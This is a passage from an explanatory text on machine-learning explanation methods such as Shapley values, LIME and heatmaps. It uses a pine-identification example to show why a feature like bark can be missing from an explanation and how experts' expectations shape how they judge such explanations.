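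Others saw the two defensible versions as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. The data also included body mass index, which the model did not use. The version that breaks correlations between features gave body mass index no importance, while the version that keeps them gave it some of the other features' importance, because it is correlated with waist circumference. They point out that giving importance to an unused feature could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute, although simpler checks for correlation exist.

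Two further experiments were meant to show when each version is the better choice. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the top features to their average values one after another, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from the version that broke the correlations. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The ranking from the version that kept the correlations recovered more of the 40 genes.

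Both results were predictable. Changing a feature that the loan model does not use cannot lower its predicted risk, so that test was bound to favour attributions that follow the model. The gene test measured how well attributions identified true causes, and the model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression method that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the credit was spread over those genes even with Shapley values that broke the correlations. So the experiments illustrate the distinction well but don't show that either version is better in general.

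The forester has to break the correlation to find out whether the model uses bark. Keeping it would show her whether bark carries information about the species, which she could have learned without the model. An explanation that gave bark half the credit would look right to her even if the model had never received any data on bark. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model in most applications where the aim is to explain it.

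*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses knowledge of why the features are correlated. In its analysis of linear models, if two features have a common cause, the causal values equal those computed by breaking the correlation, and if each feature influences the other, they equal those computed by keeping it. A tree's species determines both its needles and its bark, so in the example bark would again get no credit from the model that uses only needles. Someone has to supply the causal knowledge, which black-box access does not provide.

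None of this helps someone who wants one stable ranking for the problem as a whole. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, whose core takes four lines, assumes only that equally good models exist which rank the features differently. In the needle and bark example, a faithful ranking puts needles first for one model and bark first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete one has to put one of the two first. The paper includes a machine-checked proof and shows that the possible compromises fall into two families, one of which uses an ensemble of models instead of a single one. A forester who has to explain one prediction by one particular model can give up stability without losing much, but she needs to remember that retraining the model could move bark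 from the top of the list to the bottom.

### Relevant features that get zero

Huang and Marques-Silva showed that a model can use a feature whose Shapley value is zero, even when the features are independent and the values are exact. This corrects the reading we have used so far, that a zero means the model does not use the feature if the method breaks the correlations between features.

The comparison uses a logical definition of relevance. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and contains no superfluous condition, like an anchor with a precision of 100%. Otherwise, it is irrelevant. Equivalently, a relevant feature belongs to at least one minimal set of changes that could alter the prediction. The comparison assumes yes-or-no features that are independent and evenly split, so every combination is equally likely.

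The first function they work through is the same as the altered pine model, in which cleaved bark makes a single-needled tree a loblolly. For a specimen with all three traits, two rules guarantee the label: "bunched and long" and "long and cleaved bark". All three traits are therefore relevant. If each trait has a 50% chance of being present, length gets a Shapley value of 0.375, bark gets 0.125, and bunching gets exactly zero because its effects cancel out. If only length is already known, learning that the needles are bunched raises the average output by 0.25. If only bark is known, learning this lowers the average by 0.25, because cleaved bark is enough by itself only when the tree is single-needled. When neither or both are known, learning that the needles are bunched changes nothing.

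The opposite error occurs for a tree with bunched, short needles and cleaved bark. "Bunched and short" guarantees "not loblolly" and is the only such rule, so bark is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is still 0.125. A computer search through functions of three and four features found many more cases, including some in which an irrelevant feature gets credit while a relevant one gets none. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the counterexamples beyond yes-or-no functions to models whose output cannot change abruptly.

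One objection is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them proves nothing. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that advocates of the method had claimed more for it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep or change the prediction, so a reader who sees a positive score for one will draw a false conclusion.

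The objection seems to me stronger against the zero for bunching than against bark's 0.125. Bark's value is defensible because bark affects the labels of single-needled trees in the altered model. It therefore has some influence on how far this tree lies from the average, and the axiom about useless features does not apply to it. The zero for bunching is a correct sum of positive and negative effects, but a user looking at a bar chart cannot distinguish it from the zero of a feature the model never uses.

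Huang and Marques-Silva at first doubted that anyone could repair the definition without making it impractical to compute. Later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argued that the problem is the choice of v and that Shapley's rule is sound. They replaced the average output with functions based on whether the output stays the same, again assuming uniform, independent features, and reported that the new scores avoid all the known bad cases. They also proposed a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems with almost no loss of speed.

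*The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same approach, with a function inspired by the study of voting power, where a coalition either wins or loses. For the pine specimen, a set of known traits is worth 1 if it guarantees the label and 0 if it does not. For the altered model, length gets two thirds of the credit, and bunching and bark get a sixth each. For the short-needled tree, bunching and length get half each and bark gets nothing. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proves that its own scores are likewise positive for every relevant feature and zero for every irrelevant one.

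With these scores, a zero would mean what most readers think it means. They leave out the comparison with an average tree, so they no longer reflect whether a trait is common or rare. They are also hard to compute from outside the model, because a guarantee has to hold for every possible tree, and a sample of queries can refute such a guarantee but not prove it. Software that can read the structure of a decision-tree model can decide relevance efficiently. In general, though, the problem is harder than the notoriously difficult NP-complete problems, unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are false.

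### What an attribution reveals about nearby cases

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. It concerns a person who sees an attribution and wants to infer how the model behaves near the case, for instance whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. The theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its values sum to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. SHAP is both complete and linear, as is Integrated Gradients, a method that needs access to the model's internals.

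The result also requires the feature to be continuous, or at least to take many values, and the baseline to include cases outside the neighbourhood that the person is asking about. The set of models under consideration must also be rich enough to contain functions made of straight pieces, as the set of moderate-sized neural networks is.

A model that uses only needle length shows how this works. The specimen has four-inch needles, half of the reference trees have two-inch needles, and the other half have six-inch needles. Because there is only one feature, completeness means that the Shapley value must equal the model's score at four inches minus its average score at two and six inches.

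| Score at 3, 4 and 5 inches | Score at 2 and at 6 inches | Shapley value of length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model in the second row reacts strongly to small changes in length, yet length gets an attribution of zero, while the model in the third row does not react to such changes at all and length gets 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, some model in the set has both. So no rule for reading attributions can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and missed detections than random guessing.

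That is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that explanations of real models are more reliable. For a simple family of one-feature curves with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP did about as well as guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. LIME and gradients did better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

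One can reply, as one can to Huang and Marques-Silva, that a Shapley value was not meant to describe small changes, since it compares the case with a baseline that may be far away. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but people use the values in the way that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

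The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give correct answers, or to the yes-or-no traits of the pine model. It is also limited to what someone can learn from the attribution alone. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. Anyone who can run KernelSHAP has the access to do this.

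Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction and keep only those that would also produce the given explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning less able to fit random data. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but becomes informative if the trees are known to be shallow. The same is true of anchors, while counterfactuals are informative only if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

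They conclude that without such knowledge explanations of this kind provide no tangible information whatsoever, which is more than they prove. If an exact Shapley value for bark, computed with the correlations broken, is not zero, the model must use bark for at least some trees, because otherwise the axiom would force the value to be zero. The models that remain possible may be as complex as before, so the explanation is uninformative in the technical sense, but a forester who suspected that the model ignored bark can learn from it that the model does not. She could not draw a comparable conclusion from a value of zero.

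The same group has since tried to make the values more useful by reporting more than one of them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use the example of a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a model of heart disease. A doctor will probably assume that similar patients have similar values, and that if the values rise with age, the predicted risk does too. The second assumption holds if the model is *additive*, a sum of separate functions of each feature. Otherwise changing one feature also shifts the values of the others. This happens even in the original pine model, where shortening the specimen's needles lowers the output by 1 but lowers the value for length by only 0.90, from 0.36 to −0.54. The value for bunching falls by the other 0.10, although the bunching itself has not changed.

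Their proposed card therefore also shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and how far each patient's prediction moves when only the age changes. If these movements stay within a narrow band around the trend in the SHAP values, the doctor can read the trend as the effect of age on the prediction. In one of their examples, the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls, and the band is so wide that the card includes a warning against reading the trend this way. They prove that SHAP values reported with a sufficiently stable region are informative by their earlier standard. For a model with strong interactions, however, the doctor may learn from the card only that the SHAP plot doesn't show how the prediction would change if her patient were older.

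## Why a feature can be missing from an explanation

A feature such as bark can be missing from an explanation for seven possible reasons, each with its own test. A forester who sees no bark in the explanation will probably conclude that the model ignores it, but several of the other causes produce exactly the same omission in the bar chart.

| Why bark is missing | Tree example | Test |
|---|---|---|
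| It was never an input | The model receives only needle measurements | Check the list of inputs |
| The model ignores it | Kellogg's pine model | Swap the bark on many trees: no output changes |
| The model uses it only for other trees | Bark decides the label only if the needles are single | Swap the bark on many trees: outputs change for others but not for this one |
| Its value equals the baseline | Every reference tree also has cleaved bark | Use reference trees with smooth bark |
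| A correlated feature received the credit | Needles share the credit in a model that uses only bark | Recompute with the correlation broken |
| The estimate is wrong | Too few queries leave bark's weight near zero | Repeat with new random seeds and other settings |
| The display dropped it or cannot express it | The chart stops at two features, or shows regions when the model uses texture | Raise K, or describe the case in other terms |

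### Where is the bark?

If a model labels a specimen a loblolly and the explanation doesn't mention bark, the easiest thing to check is whether the model's inputs include bark. *Automated identification of tree species from images* (Fiel and Sablatnig, 2011) describes a program for Austria's federal forests that turns each bark photograph grey before analysing it, because colour varies too much with the light and the camera. A forester who recognises Scots pines by their orange upper trunks will never find that colour in an explanation of this program's output. Fiel and Sablatnig also found no way to count the needles in a bunch, because the needles overlap in the pictures, so the program cannot use the trait that, by Kellogg's account, divides the pine species fairly evenly.

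Someone with only black-box access may not have a reliable list of the features the model receives. A web form can include a question about bark and then discard the answer, and no number of queries will distinguish this from a model that receives the answer but doesn't use it.

Next, she can ask for every number the software computed. LIME shows K features, and the user has to choose K, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists among the method's drawbacks. Raising K brings back features that the cut-off removed. She should also check whether the software has split bark into several columns. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that a model of people's incomes may receive occupation as 15 separate yes-or-no columns, each with its own attribution. If the software split bark types the same way, every bark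 column could fall outside the top five even if their attributions added together would have ranked first.

The most informative test is for the forester to change only the bark of many trees and count how many outputs change, which she can do without the explanation software. In Kellogg's pine model, none of the eight combinations changes its label. In the altered model, where bark decides the label of single-needled trees, four of the eight change, all of them single-needled. Her own specimen has bunched needles and keeps its label, so this model uses bark but not for her tree. If the model outputs a probability, she should compare probabilities, since a probability can change while the label stays the same.

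If swapping the bark doesn't change the output for any of 300 randomly chosen trees, she can be 95% confident that it would change the output for no more than about 1% of such trees. For n trees, the limit is roughly 3/n.

Changing one trait at a time can still miss a feature the model uses. Take the model that labels a tree a loblolly if it has at least two of the three traits, and suppose every tree in the sample has either all three or none. Changing the bark alone never changes a label, because the two needle traits already decide it. To discover that bark counts, the forester has to change it together with a needle trait, or start from trees with a mixture of traits.

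If swapping the bark does change the output for her specimen, the model uses bark and the explanation left it out, possibly because of the baseline. For example, a stricter model might require cleaved bark as well as long, bunched needles. If every reference tree has cleaved bark, learning that the specimen has it too adds nothing, so its Shapley value is zero. If the reference trees all have smooth bark instead, and their needles stay as they were in the earlier example (80% bunched, 60% long), bark gets 0.73 out of the 1.00 to be divided. Something similar can happen with photographs. LIME covers a patch with its average colour, and smooth grey beech bark may look much the same afterwards.

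An explanation method can also assign part of the credit to correlated traits, as happened with needles for the model that used only bark. This occurs when the method preserves the correlations in the data. If it breaks them, the credit goes to bark.

That leaves errors in the estimate. Running the software again with new random seeds shows how much the numbers vary by chance. Patel used this variation as a baseline in an experiment on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Patel sorted people's ages into three, five or ten ranges, with boundaries drawn in two ways, and gave the model only the midpoint of each person's range. Patel generated explanations for the same 120 people with their exact ages and with the midpoints.

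In all six versions, KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it usually varies between runs. LIME's did so in only two, and in the other four, someone who hadn't measured that variation could have mistaken noise for an effect of the ranges. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run, but KernelSHAP evaluated the model 60,000 times (1,500 sets of features, each averaged over 40 reference people), compared with 5,000 for LIME. The ranges rarely changed which features ranked highest, so they would seldom have removed age from a short list.

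Rerunning an explanation with new seeds reveals only random errors. A false zero caused by the settings may recur in every run, so the forester should vary the settings as well as the seeds. For example, KernelSHAP's standard software can select features automatically and give the others a weight of exactly zero, which is why Patel switched the selection off. Similarly, LIME's weight for a feature can be zero at one bandwidth and nonzero at another.

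### Asking a second method

Many practitioners instead check one explanation method against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. When comparing methods, they cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. They did not usually compare the numbers themselves, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things.

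Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists. They applied these and four other measures to six explanation methods. For a neural network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the 11 most important words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The measure is strict, because moving the top word to the bottom of the list shifts every other word by one place and reduces rank agreement to zero, even though the two lists contain the same words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better and shared 95% of their top patches.

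Feature agreement can also overstate how similar two explanations are. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in explanations for data that had only seven features per criminal defendant. Any two selections of five features out of seven share at least three, so the score could not fall below 0.6, and random selections would average 0.71.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the altered pine model and the specimen with all three traits, LIME with the halving kernel gives bark half as much weight as needle length, while Shapley values give it about a seventh as much. The anchor "bunched and long" leaves bark out, and so does the only single-trait counterfactual, which shortens the needles. All four are correct by their own definitions. According to *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), the most basic reason for disagreement is that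 researchers have formalised the idea of a good explanation in many ways, so even faithful explanations can differ. Different settings add to the disagreement, as does different software for supposedly the same formula.

A second explanation that mentions bark therefore doesn't prove that the first was wrong to omit it. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed that the person did not know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) repeats their conclusion that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any, and responds by training models on which the methods agree more. That conclusion holds for someone who can only compare bar charts, but a person who can query the model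 can swap the bark and find out whether it affects this output.

### Why a model can do without bark

Models often don't use a useful feature they are given, because training rewards correct labels and a model can often produce those without every informative feature. For example, an algorithm that grows a decision tree adds a question only if the answer helps separate training examples that are still mixed. If questions about needles already separate all the examples, a question about bark adds nothing, even if bark would be informative on its own. Many training methods also penalise complexity, which further discourages redundant features.

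When two traits are equally useful, chance can decide which one a neural network relies on. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on the same data to identify birds, changing only the random starting weights. Birdwatchers use two field marks to distinguish the bird in the paper's example from similar species. On the same photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted one mark for the first network and the other for the second. Pazzani and colleagues attribute this to deep learning, which finds one sufficient way to separate classes rather than every way.

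A simple example shows how starting weights could have this effect. Suppose the two marks always occur together, and each mark's influence on the output is the product of two weights, one in each layer of a simple network. If the two weights in each product start equal, training in small steps multiplies both influences by the same factor. If the influences start at 0.02 and 0.001 and grow until they add up to 1, they end at about 0.95 and 0.05. In a single-layer model, training adds the same amount to both, so they end at about 0.51 and 0.49. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows that a small initial difference can leave one mark with most of the influence.

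The evidence from the birds is thin because Pazzani and colleagues show only one photograph and do not report how often networks divide the marks this way. A heatmap also cannot establish that a network ignores a mark. In another of their examples, Grad-CAM and a method that covers parts of the image produced different heatmaps for the same network. A more direct test would have been to cover each field mark in turn and check whether the species label changed. The general claim is still plausible, because ordinary training does not require a network to use both marks.

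### How well bark identifies a tree

How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring bark depends on what else it can use. Leaves seem to be better evidence than bark. Homan and du Preez (2021) trained a system on 50 species, and its top five guesses included the correct species for 94.04% of the leaf images and 83.04% of the bark images. Fiel and Sablatnig's program identified 93.6% of leaf photographs and 69.7% of bark photographs, but that comparison is less fair because the leaves came from five species and the bark from eleven.

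Fiel and Sablatnig also asked two employees of the federal forests to identify 99 of the bark photographs, nine per species. A biologist identified 56.6% of them, and a forest ranger with more than 15 years of practical experience identified 77.8%. The program got about 66% right. Both experts had the most trouble telling the three pine species and the larch apart. The program had similar trouble, labelling six of the nine larches and three of the nine Scots pines as black pines.

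This was a test of two people, who saw only a section of bark about the size of an A4 sheet. Both said they normally use other characteristics too, such as where the tree grows and its buds. None of the three pines was a loblolly. Still, the result suggests that close-up bark is a poor guide for telling pines apart, which is part of what Kellogg's model has to do. Kellogg may well learn more from bark in the woods, where he can see the whole trunk.

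Newer networks can do much better. *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) lists earlier results ranging from between 31% and 57% on collections of 101 species to 93.9% for single photographs of 23 Canadian species. The researchers' own small network reached 96.64% on 20 species from Bangladesh. They warn that this is an upper bound, because they took 10 to 40 photographs of each tree and divided the photographs rather than the trees between training and testing, so the network could be tested on trunks it had trained on.

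Ali and colleagues wanted to know whether the network relied on bark or on the background, which might reveal where a photograph was taken. They made Grad-CAM heatmaps for one correctly identified photograph of each species. The colour concentrated on the trunk for every species except the royal palm, whose map was almost uniform. However, the photographers stood only 20 to 60 cm from the trees, so the trunk must have filled much of the frame in many pictures.

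They therefore tested the heatmaps on 200 photographs. In the deletion test, they gradually removed the regions that the heatmap ranked highest and tracked the network's probability for the species. A lower average probability means that the heatmap better identified what the network uses. The average was 0.298, compared with 0.342 for a random map. In the insertion test, they added regions in the same order, so a higher average is better, and got 0.476, compared with 0.354 for a random map. They also replaced the learned weights in the last part of the network with random numbers. The heatmaps became nearly uniform, so their pattern depended on what the network had learned.

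The heatmaps are better than random ones, but the difference in the deletion test is small. Ali and colleagues expected this, because a texture covers the whole trunk and removing one piece leaves plenty of it. A map that ranked the regions badly would also produce a small difference, and the deletion test does not distinguish between the two causes.

The maps were of little use for understanding mistakes. When the network chose the wrong species, its heatmaps for the wrong and the correct species covered the same patch of bark. They showed where the evidence was, but not which quality of the bark had favoured one species over the other. They also could not show the effect of colour, which has a separate pathway in the network, because Ali and colleagues computed the maps at the end of the texture pathway, before colour joins it for the last time.

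### Textures that regions cannot express

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *BarkXAI*, argue that methods that highlight regions are unsuited to bark. These methods work well for animals and vehicles, where a user can recognise a highlighted paw or wheel. But a forester identifies bark by qualities of the whole surface, such as ruggedness, stripes and smoothness. A model may rely heavily on ruggedness, but an explanation made of patches cannot represent it. LIME has the same difficulty with a photograph's sepia tone.

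BarkXAI keeps most of LIME's procedure but replaces the patches with changes to the whole image. One change shifts the colours, and others smooth the bark, rotate or flip the picture, remove the grooves, or remove the surface between them. If removing the grooves greatly changes the network's probability for the correct species, the grooves mattered. The method requires only black-box access.

Huang and colleagues tried the method on a network that identifies 21 species with an accuracy of over 90%. They had trained it on photographs from Indiana, and removing the grooves or the surface affected its predictions most. To compare BarkXAI with other methods, they had people look at 20 photographs of each species and rank five qualities (rugged, plated, furrowed, vertically striped and smooth) by their importance for identifying the tree. They measured agreement with these rankings using Kendall's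 tau. Five qualities form ten pairs, so

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 10

A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With a linear surrogate, BarkXAI averaged 0.93 for American sycamore, 0.24 for Eastern white pine and 0.01 for sugar maple. TCAV, a method that uses example pictures of each quality and needs access to the network's internals, scored 0.42, −0.28 and 0.19 for the same species, in the same order. Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, scored −0.24, 0.20 and 0.03 when asked to rank the qualities itself.

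These scores measure plausibility, because they compare rankings with what people consider important. A method that ignored the network and repeated the human rankings would score a perfect 1. Llama 3.2 had no access to the network, so its rankings were not explanations of the network, but the comparison treats them the same way. The scores cannot show whether BarkXAI correctly describes what the network does.

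The switches for the image changes also do not correspond directly to the five qualities. Huang and colleagues reasonably define the importance of "rugged" as the effect of removing the grooves, but they define the importance of "plated" as the average effect of certain rotations and flips. They acknowledge that other definitions are possible. The effect of removing the grooves is easier to defend because anyone can check it by resubmitting the altered photograph. But a photograph without grooves does not look like any real trunk, and the network may be reacting partly to how strange it looks.

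## What experts expect an explanation to mention

Kellogg knew why his pine model did not use bark, but he still objected because the model did not identify trees the way he does. Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how something works a *mental model*. An expert reading an explanation has at least two, one of the subject and one of the software.

### Mental models of trees and of software

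The idea goes back to *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943), which proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of the outside world in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. Similarly, an engineer represents a planned bridge in numbers and uses them to predict what load the bridge will bear. Such a model can look nothing like the real thing. Craik's example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations in the same way a tide does. He also warned that every model is bound to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

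According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to mental model theory, most cognitive scientists assumed that people reason by the laws of logic until Philip Johnson-Laird published *Mental Models* in 1983. Johnson-Laird argued that people build models from what they perceive, and that each model's structure corresponds to the structure of what it represents.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman studied the pictures people form of devices. He watched experienced users of pocket calculators press the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. Some called this a superstition. He concluded that mental models are incomplete, unstable and often technically wrong, but good enough for people to get their work done.

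The forester's *domain mental model* is her idea of how the subject works, such as which traits identify a loblolly. Her *system mental model* is her idea of how the machine reaches its outputs. Norman's calculator users had poor system mental models. Kellogg had a perfect system mental model but judged the machine by his domain mental model.

Most users have no diagram of how the model works, so they may assume at first that it works as they do. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people make sense of an unfamiliar actor partly by imagining what they would have done in its place. People, including students of AI, also do this with machines. For example, a forester who always checks bark would expect the software to check it too, even before she had seen an explanation. If an explanation is incomplete,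 users may fill the gap with a wrong assumption.

### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications by philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists on how people explain things. Miller thought that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

One of Miller's main findings is that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened instead of something else. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers only the first question, since heat is also a reason to turn on the air conditioning. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*, and a good answer cites a difference between them. In his example, a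 program sorts arthropods by their legs, eyes and wings. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a fly and not a beetle, the answer should mention the eyes, because a fly has five and a beetle has two, and leave out the legs, because both have six. If the foil were a spider, the legs would be a good answer, because a spider has eight.

A forester's foil is usually a particular species that she might have confused with this one. If both species have the same bark, she has no reason to expect the explanation to mention it. Attribution methods use a different foil, which for Shapley values is in effect the average of the reference trees. Sometimes the forester's question has no answer, and the usual bar chart would not show this. For example, the pine model labels Eastern white pines as loblollies, so nothing in it can explain why a specimen is a loblolly rather than a white pine.

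People also mention only a few of an event's causes when they explain it. Miller describes a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, whose causal diagram contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People prefer to mention abnormal causes. The Challenger explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the air, but the seals are a better explanation because there is oxygen at every launch.

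Other preferences can conflict when an explanation leaves out bark. People like explanations that cite few causes and cover many facts. In one experiment, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and preferred pregnancy as the explanation to three separate causes. In a later experiment on similar cases, people still tended to choose the single cause, though less strongly, when the figures made the separate causes more likely. An explanation that needs only two needle traits should therefore be attractive for its simplicity. But people also prefer explanations that agree with what they already believe. In a passage that Kellogg quotes, Miller reports the view that a good explanation must be relevant to the listener's mental model. For Kellogg, the conflict with what he knew about trees mattered more than simplicity.

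Miller also describes an experiment in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to the most requests for clarification. An explanation counted as complete if it listed every cause the software used. A chart that leaves out bark because it has room for only two features is therefore incomplete, but leaving out bark because the model doesn't use it doesn't make a chart incomplete. The experiment supports showing more features, but it doesn't show how people react when the full list still lacks something they expected.

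Miller's most direct criticism of existing methods is that extracting and displaying the causes of a decision, which he calls *causal attribution*, does not yet explain it. To explain it, someone must choose the causes that answer the listener's question and convey them in a way she can understand. This is partly a matter of definition, since a forester can learn something from a bar chart whatever we call it. But the criticism does identify something missing from the chart, which shows a zero for bark without giving a reason, such as that the needles alone were enough to separate the training trees. Kellogg already had a reason of this kind and was still unhappy, so better communication would not have won him over.

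Some of Miller's advice is risky for the same reason. He suggests that designers who want to generate trust should consider simplicity and agreement with prior beliefs alongside likelihood, or even above it. A designer who took this literally could mention bark in the explanation of a model that ignores bark.

### What "essential" can mean

When an expert calls bark essential, she may mean that it is necessary, highly diagnostic, causally basic, easy to observe or customary. These are different claims, and some fit bark better than others.

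A young loblolly has not yet grown the deep furrows of an old trunk, so cleaved bark is not necessary for a tree to be a loblolly. Necessary traits can also be useless for identification. All pines have needles, so needles cannot distinguish one pine from another.

A better reason to mention bark is that it is diagnostic. Psychologists measure this by *cue validity*, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. Suppose a wood has 100 trees, of which 40 are mature loblollies with cleaved bark, and 10 of the other 60 trees have cleaved bark too. Of the 50 trees with cleaved bark, 40 are loblollies, so the cue validity of bark is 0.8. A tree picked at random has only a 0.4 probability of being a loblolly. But if the loblollies are also the only trees with long, bunched needles, someone who has seen the needles learns nothing more from the bark about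 whether the tree is a loblolly.

*User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, by Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani, uses this distinction to explain why a neural network can fail to use marks that bird guides consider important. A mark with high cue validity may not be necessary for telling the species apart. The forester's view of bark and the model's zero can therefore both be correct, because she is describing how informative bark is by itself and the zero reflects how much it adds to the information from the needles.

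Bark is no more causally basic than needles, since both result from the tree's species and neither causes it. Miller describes experiments in which people judged explanations of why something belongs to a kind. They much preferred explanations that cited properties a thing has because of its kind, such as a bee's stinger, to ones that cited properties it merely happens to have, such as the mark that beekeepers paint on queens. Bark and needles are both like the stinger, so this preference could explain why a forester would reject a model that relied on where the photograph was taken, but not why she would reject one that relied on needles. In medicine, by contrast, a feature missing from the explanation may be a cause of the patient's decline and something a nurse can treat.

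Bark is also easy to observe. It is at eye level all year round, while the needles of a tall pine may be out of reach and those on the ground may have fallen from another tree. Kellogg probably has something like this in mind when he complains that the model starts with the trait that is hardest for people to observe. But the model receives all three traits at once, so it gets needle data as easily as bark data. The difficulty falls on whoever enters the data, and they will make more mistakes if the model requires traits they can't easily see.

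Finally, checking bark may be a custom that foresters learn from their teachers and expect of each other. They might think a colleague careless for identifying a pine without looking at the trunk, but they can't infer carelessness when a decision tree doesn't use bark.

### Botanical keys and field practice

Experts on pines do not all rely on the same traits, partly because they work with different material. A botanical key is a decision tree in which the reader chooses between two descriptions at each step until one species is left. Keys to pines commonly begin with the number of needles in a bunch and go on to traits such as needle length and cones. A botanist can examine these on a cut branch, even a dried one, while a forester among standing trees can use the trunk, the shape of the crown and where the tree grows.

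Kellogg's pine model resembles the beginning of such a key. A botanist used to keys might not miss the bark and might instead ask about the cones, which Kellogg never mentions.

In Fiel and Sablatnig's bark test, the forest ranger did much better than the biologist. If the ranger can generally tell more from bark, he has more reason to expect an explanation to mention it. But two people are far too few to show how much foresters and botanists differ.

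Similar differences exist in other fields. Sevastjanova and El-Assady suggest in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that linguists from computational and theoretical backgrounds may disagree about how much common words such as "the" and "of" matter in analysing a text. An explanation that omitted these words could look fine to one linguist and wrong to another.

### How birders and radiologists explain

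Pazzani and colleagues interviewed experts over video as the experts identified birds in photographs or made diagnoses from X-rays. One birder identified a Bell's vireo by circling its parts one by one and describing them. Its legs were thicker than a warbler's, and its bill was slightly thicker. It had only faint "spectacles" around the eyes, weak wing bars and a longish tail. The birder then named the gray vireo as the species most easily confused with it and said how the two differ. This fits Miller's account of contrasts well, with warblers as the foil for the family and the gray vireo as the foil for the species.

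A radiologist outlined several masses on a chest X-ray and described them as dense, numerous and varying in size, which suggested cancer that had spread. He also drew the normal outline of the aorta and the branches of the pulmonary arteries. These helped show which shapes did not belong, though they were not evidence of cancer themselves. An attribution method would have trouble producing this part of his explanation, because such methods only score features by their effect on the output.

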